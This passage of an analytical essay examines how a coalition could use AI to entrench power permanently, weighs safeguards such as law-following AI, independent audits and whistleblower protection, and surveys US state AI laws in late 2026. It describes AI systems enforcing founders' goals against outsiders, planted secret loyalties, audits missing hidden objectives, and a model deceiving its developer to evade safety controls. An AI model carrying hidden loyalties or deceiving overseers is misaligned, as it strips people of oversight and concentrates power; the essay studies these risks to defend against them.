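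A written record of the goals is not enough, because each generation can read it differently. The institution could also store the AI systems that understood the original goals, or perhaps digital emulations of the founders' brains, and consult them about difficult cases. AI systems would carry out the goals and check one another's work. If one began to depart from the goals, the others could replace it with a saved copy. The institution would not have to persuade each new generation or pass power to a successor.

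After that, only an outside force could stop the institution. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. No human rival would then be strong enough to overthrow it, and it could spread its copies widely enough to survive natural disasters, though an alien civilisation might still be a threat.

If this is right, the members' unity matters most at the beginning. They have to agree on the goals and hold together until the system is running. After that, the system no longer depends on their loyalty to each other.

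### Where the argument is weakest

The part of the argument about preserving information is the most detailed and the easiest to believe. The claims about how the institution would behave are much more speculative. Holden Karnofsky, who had made a similar claim about stable future societies, called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. The argument also depends on operator alignment holding for as long as the institution lasts.

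Even perfectly preserved goals may not settle a case that nobody foresaw. Suppose the founders agree that each member has one vote, and one of them later makes a thousand digital copies of himself. Even if the rule is stored without error, it does not specify whether he now has one vote or 1,001. The institution could ask emulations of the founders, but his emulation would probably answer differently from the others. Whoever briefed the emulations on what had happened since their time could also influence their decision.

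An emulation of a single ruler would at least represent one person, while a coalition would store its disagreements along with its goals. Majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The founders would also have to agree on a rule for the AI to use in resolving such conflicts.

Members may also change their minds. An AI that follows their current wishes doesn't lock in any goals, while one that enforces the original goals against their wishes leaves members with second thoughts as powerless as outsiders. They could compromise by allowing amendments, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution's goals might require it to change or stop. Every amendment would reopen the bargaining, but a careful founder might prefer that to being stuck with a mistake.

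An institution with a 1% chance of ending in any given century has about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. To have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, it would need to reduce the risk to about 0.01% per century. An institution that learned from near misses might manage that, but there is no evidence about risks so small over periods so long.

None of this would be much comfort to people living under a coalition that lasted only 200 years. An AI that misinterpreted its founders' goals could still keep outsiders out of power. The risk of misinterpretation is therefore a better reason to doubt that the founders would get what they wanted than to expect anyone else to regain control.

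### Safeguards that make it harder to close ranks

A coalition might need to hold together only until its AI takes over, so safeguards have to work before then. They can make the coalition's members depend on more people, or make their plans harder to hide.

Rulers have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people might refuse illegal ones. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to refuse them too. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that governments should verify that agents will do so before giving them any official power. A coalition would then have to find human helpers for its illegal plans or change the law first, and either would give others more time to notice.

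Soldiers make up their own minds about an order, but a million copies of one model would probably all interpret it the same way, so one mistaken or corrupted interpretation could bring every copy over to the coalition's side. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. It also warns that AI may struggle when two sides make contradictory claims about what the law requires, and that planting a secret loyalty in an AI may not be illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether aligning AI with the law is technically feasible.

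Sharing access to the strongest models would let outsiders check a coalition's claims and prepare a defence. It would also spread dangerous abilities, so Forethought proposes different access rules for different abilities. Most people, including opposition parties and foreign governments, could use AI for strategic advice. Those who protect critical systems would get new hacking tools before anyone else. Military AI would stay restricted, but several public bodies would oversee it.

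Independent audits could expose a plan early, though current methods often miss hidden objectives. Whistleblower protection makes each additional accomplice riskier for the plotters. If 20 people know a secret and each has a 2% chance of revealing it, it stays secret 67% of the time. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, that falls to 36%. This protection helps less as AI replaces staff, so Forethought also wants AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

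Institutions that need many people's consent do the most to prevent a small group from acting alone, but only if the group can't proceed without that consent. Dean Ball warns that people could lose their influence while still voting. A legislature that can cut off a project's electricity has more power over it than one that only receives its reports. Forethought suggests that human teams should keep control of separate stages of AI development even after AI could do all the work. That would be expensive, and a company racing its rivals would be tempted to abandon the arrangement.

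### What is in force in late 2026

Most of the binding AI rules in the United States come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

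In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to manage their own risks while letting public bodies check those companies' claims. They think California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027 (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). Illinois's law takes effect the same month and goes further by requiring large developers, from January 2028, to have an annual audit by an independent expert and publish a redacted report (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). The voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September does not specify a common auditor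 or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

| Safeguard | What it does to a coalition | Position in the United States, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses illegal orders | Makes it find human helpers or change the law | A proposal |
| Shared access to models | Helps outsiders check and resist it | Mostly the companies' choice |
| Independent audits | Make deception harder to sustain | Voluntary; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 |
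| Whistleblower protection | Makes recruiting accomplices riskier | In force in California; federal bill pending |
| Courts, legislatures and staff whose consent is needed | Increase the number of people who must agree | In place, but AI could make some of them easier to bypass |

Whistleblower protection is the most developed safeguard, but it still has large gaps. Ordinary laws protect people who report crimes, but many AI risks come from conduct that is not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

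California now bans retaliation against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets them sue. Late amendments to the law narrowed the group it protects (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who found a secret loyalty by chance might not qualify. A federal bill would protect current and former employees and contractors. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November (Legal 500, 2026, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*).

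The state laws also focus on accidents and misuse more than on a company's own leaders. California's list of reportable incidents includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, but it might not cover a model that helps the developer's chief executive deceive everyone else. The laws apply to AI developers, so they would do little to restrain a president who worked with one.

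### What safety coalitions would lose

A group trying to prevent a disaster may also need to act together quickly and keep some things secret. If outsiders can read its files, copy its models and veto its decisions, it may be unable to slow a dangerous race. Forethought concedes that a centralised project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and protect models better against theft, even though it would make a coup easier. Dean Ball, who wants power to remain balanced, accepts that a few serious risks need collective action but would keep that action as narrow as possible.

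The conflict is much more serious for some safeguards than for others. Companies that agree to slow down need audits and whistleblowers themselves, because each has to know whether the others are cheating. Sharing access to models is a problem, because a model that helps a rival check the coalition's work may also help the rival build a weapon. The members could reduce this risk by letting inspectors test a model without giving them a copy.

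Requiring regular consent is harder to reconcile with safety. Suppose legislatures must renew a slowdown every five years, and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing. The agreement has only a 59% chance of lasting 30 years without a break. A lapse might be harmless if governments quickly renewed the agreement, but one company could use that time to train a model that nobody could control. A permanent agreement avoids that danger but leaves outsiders with no way to end it if the members abuse their power.

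One compromise would be to let a small group order a halt at short notice, but require much broader consent to start a new training run or use the models against anyone. The halt would have to apply to the group's own models too, because the power to stop everyone else's AI while running its own would give the group a dominant position.
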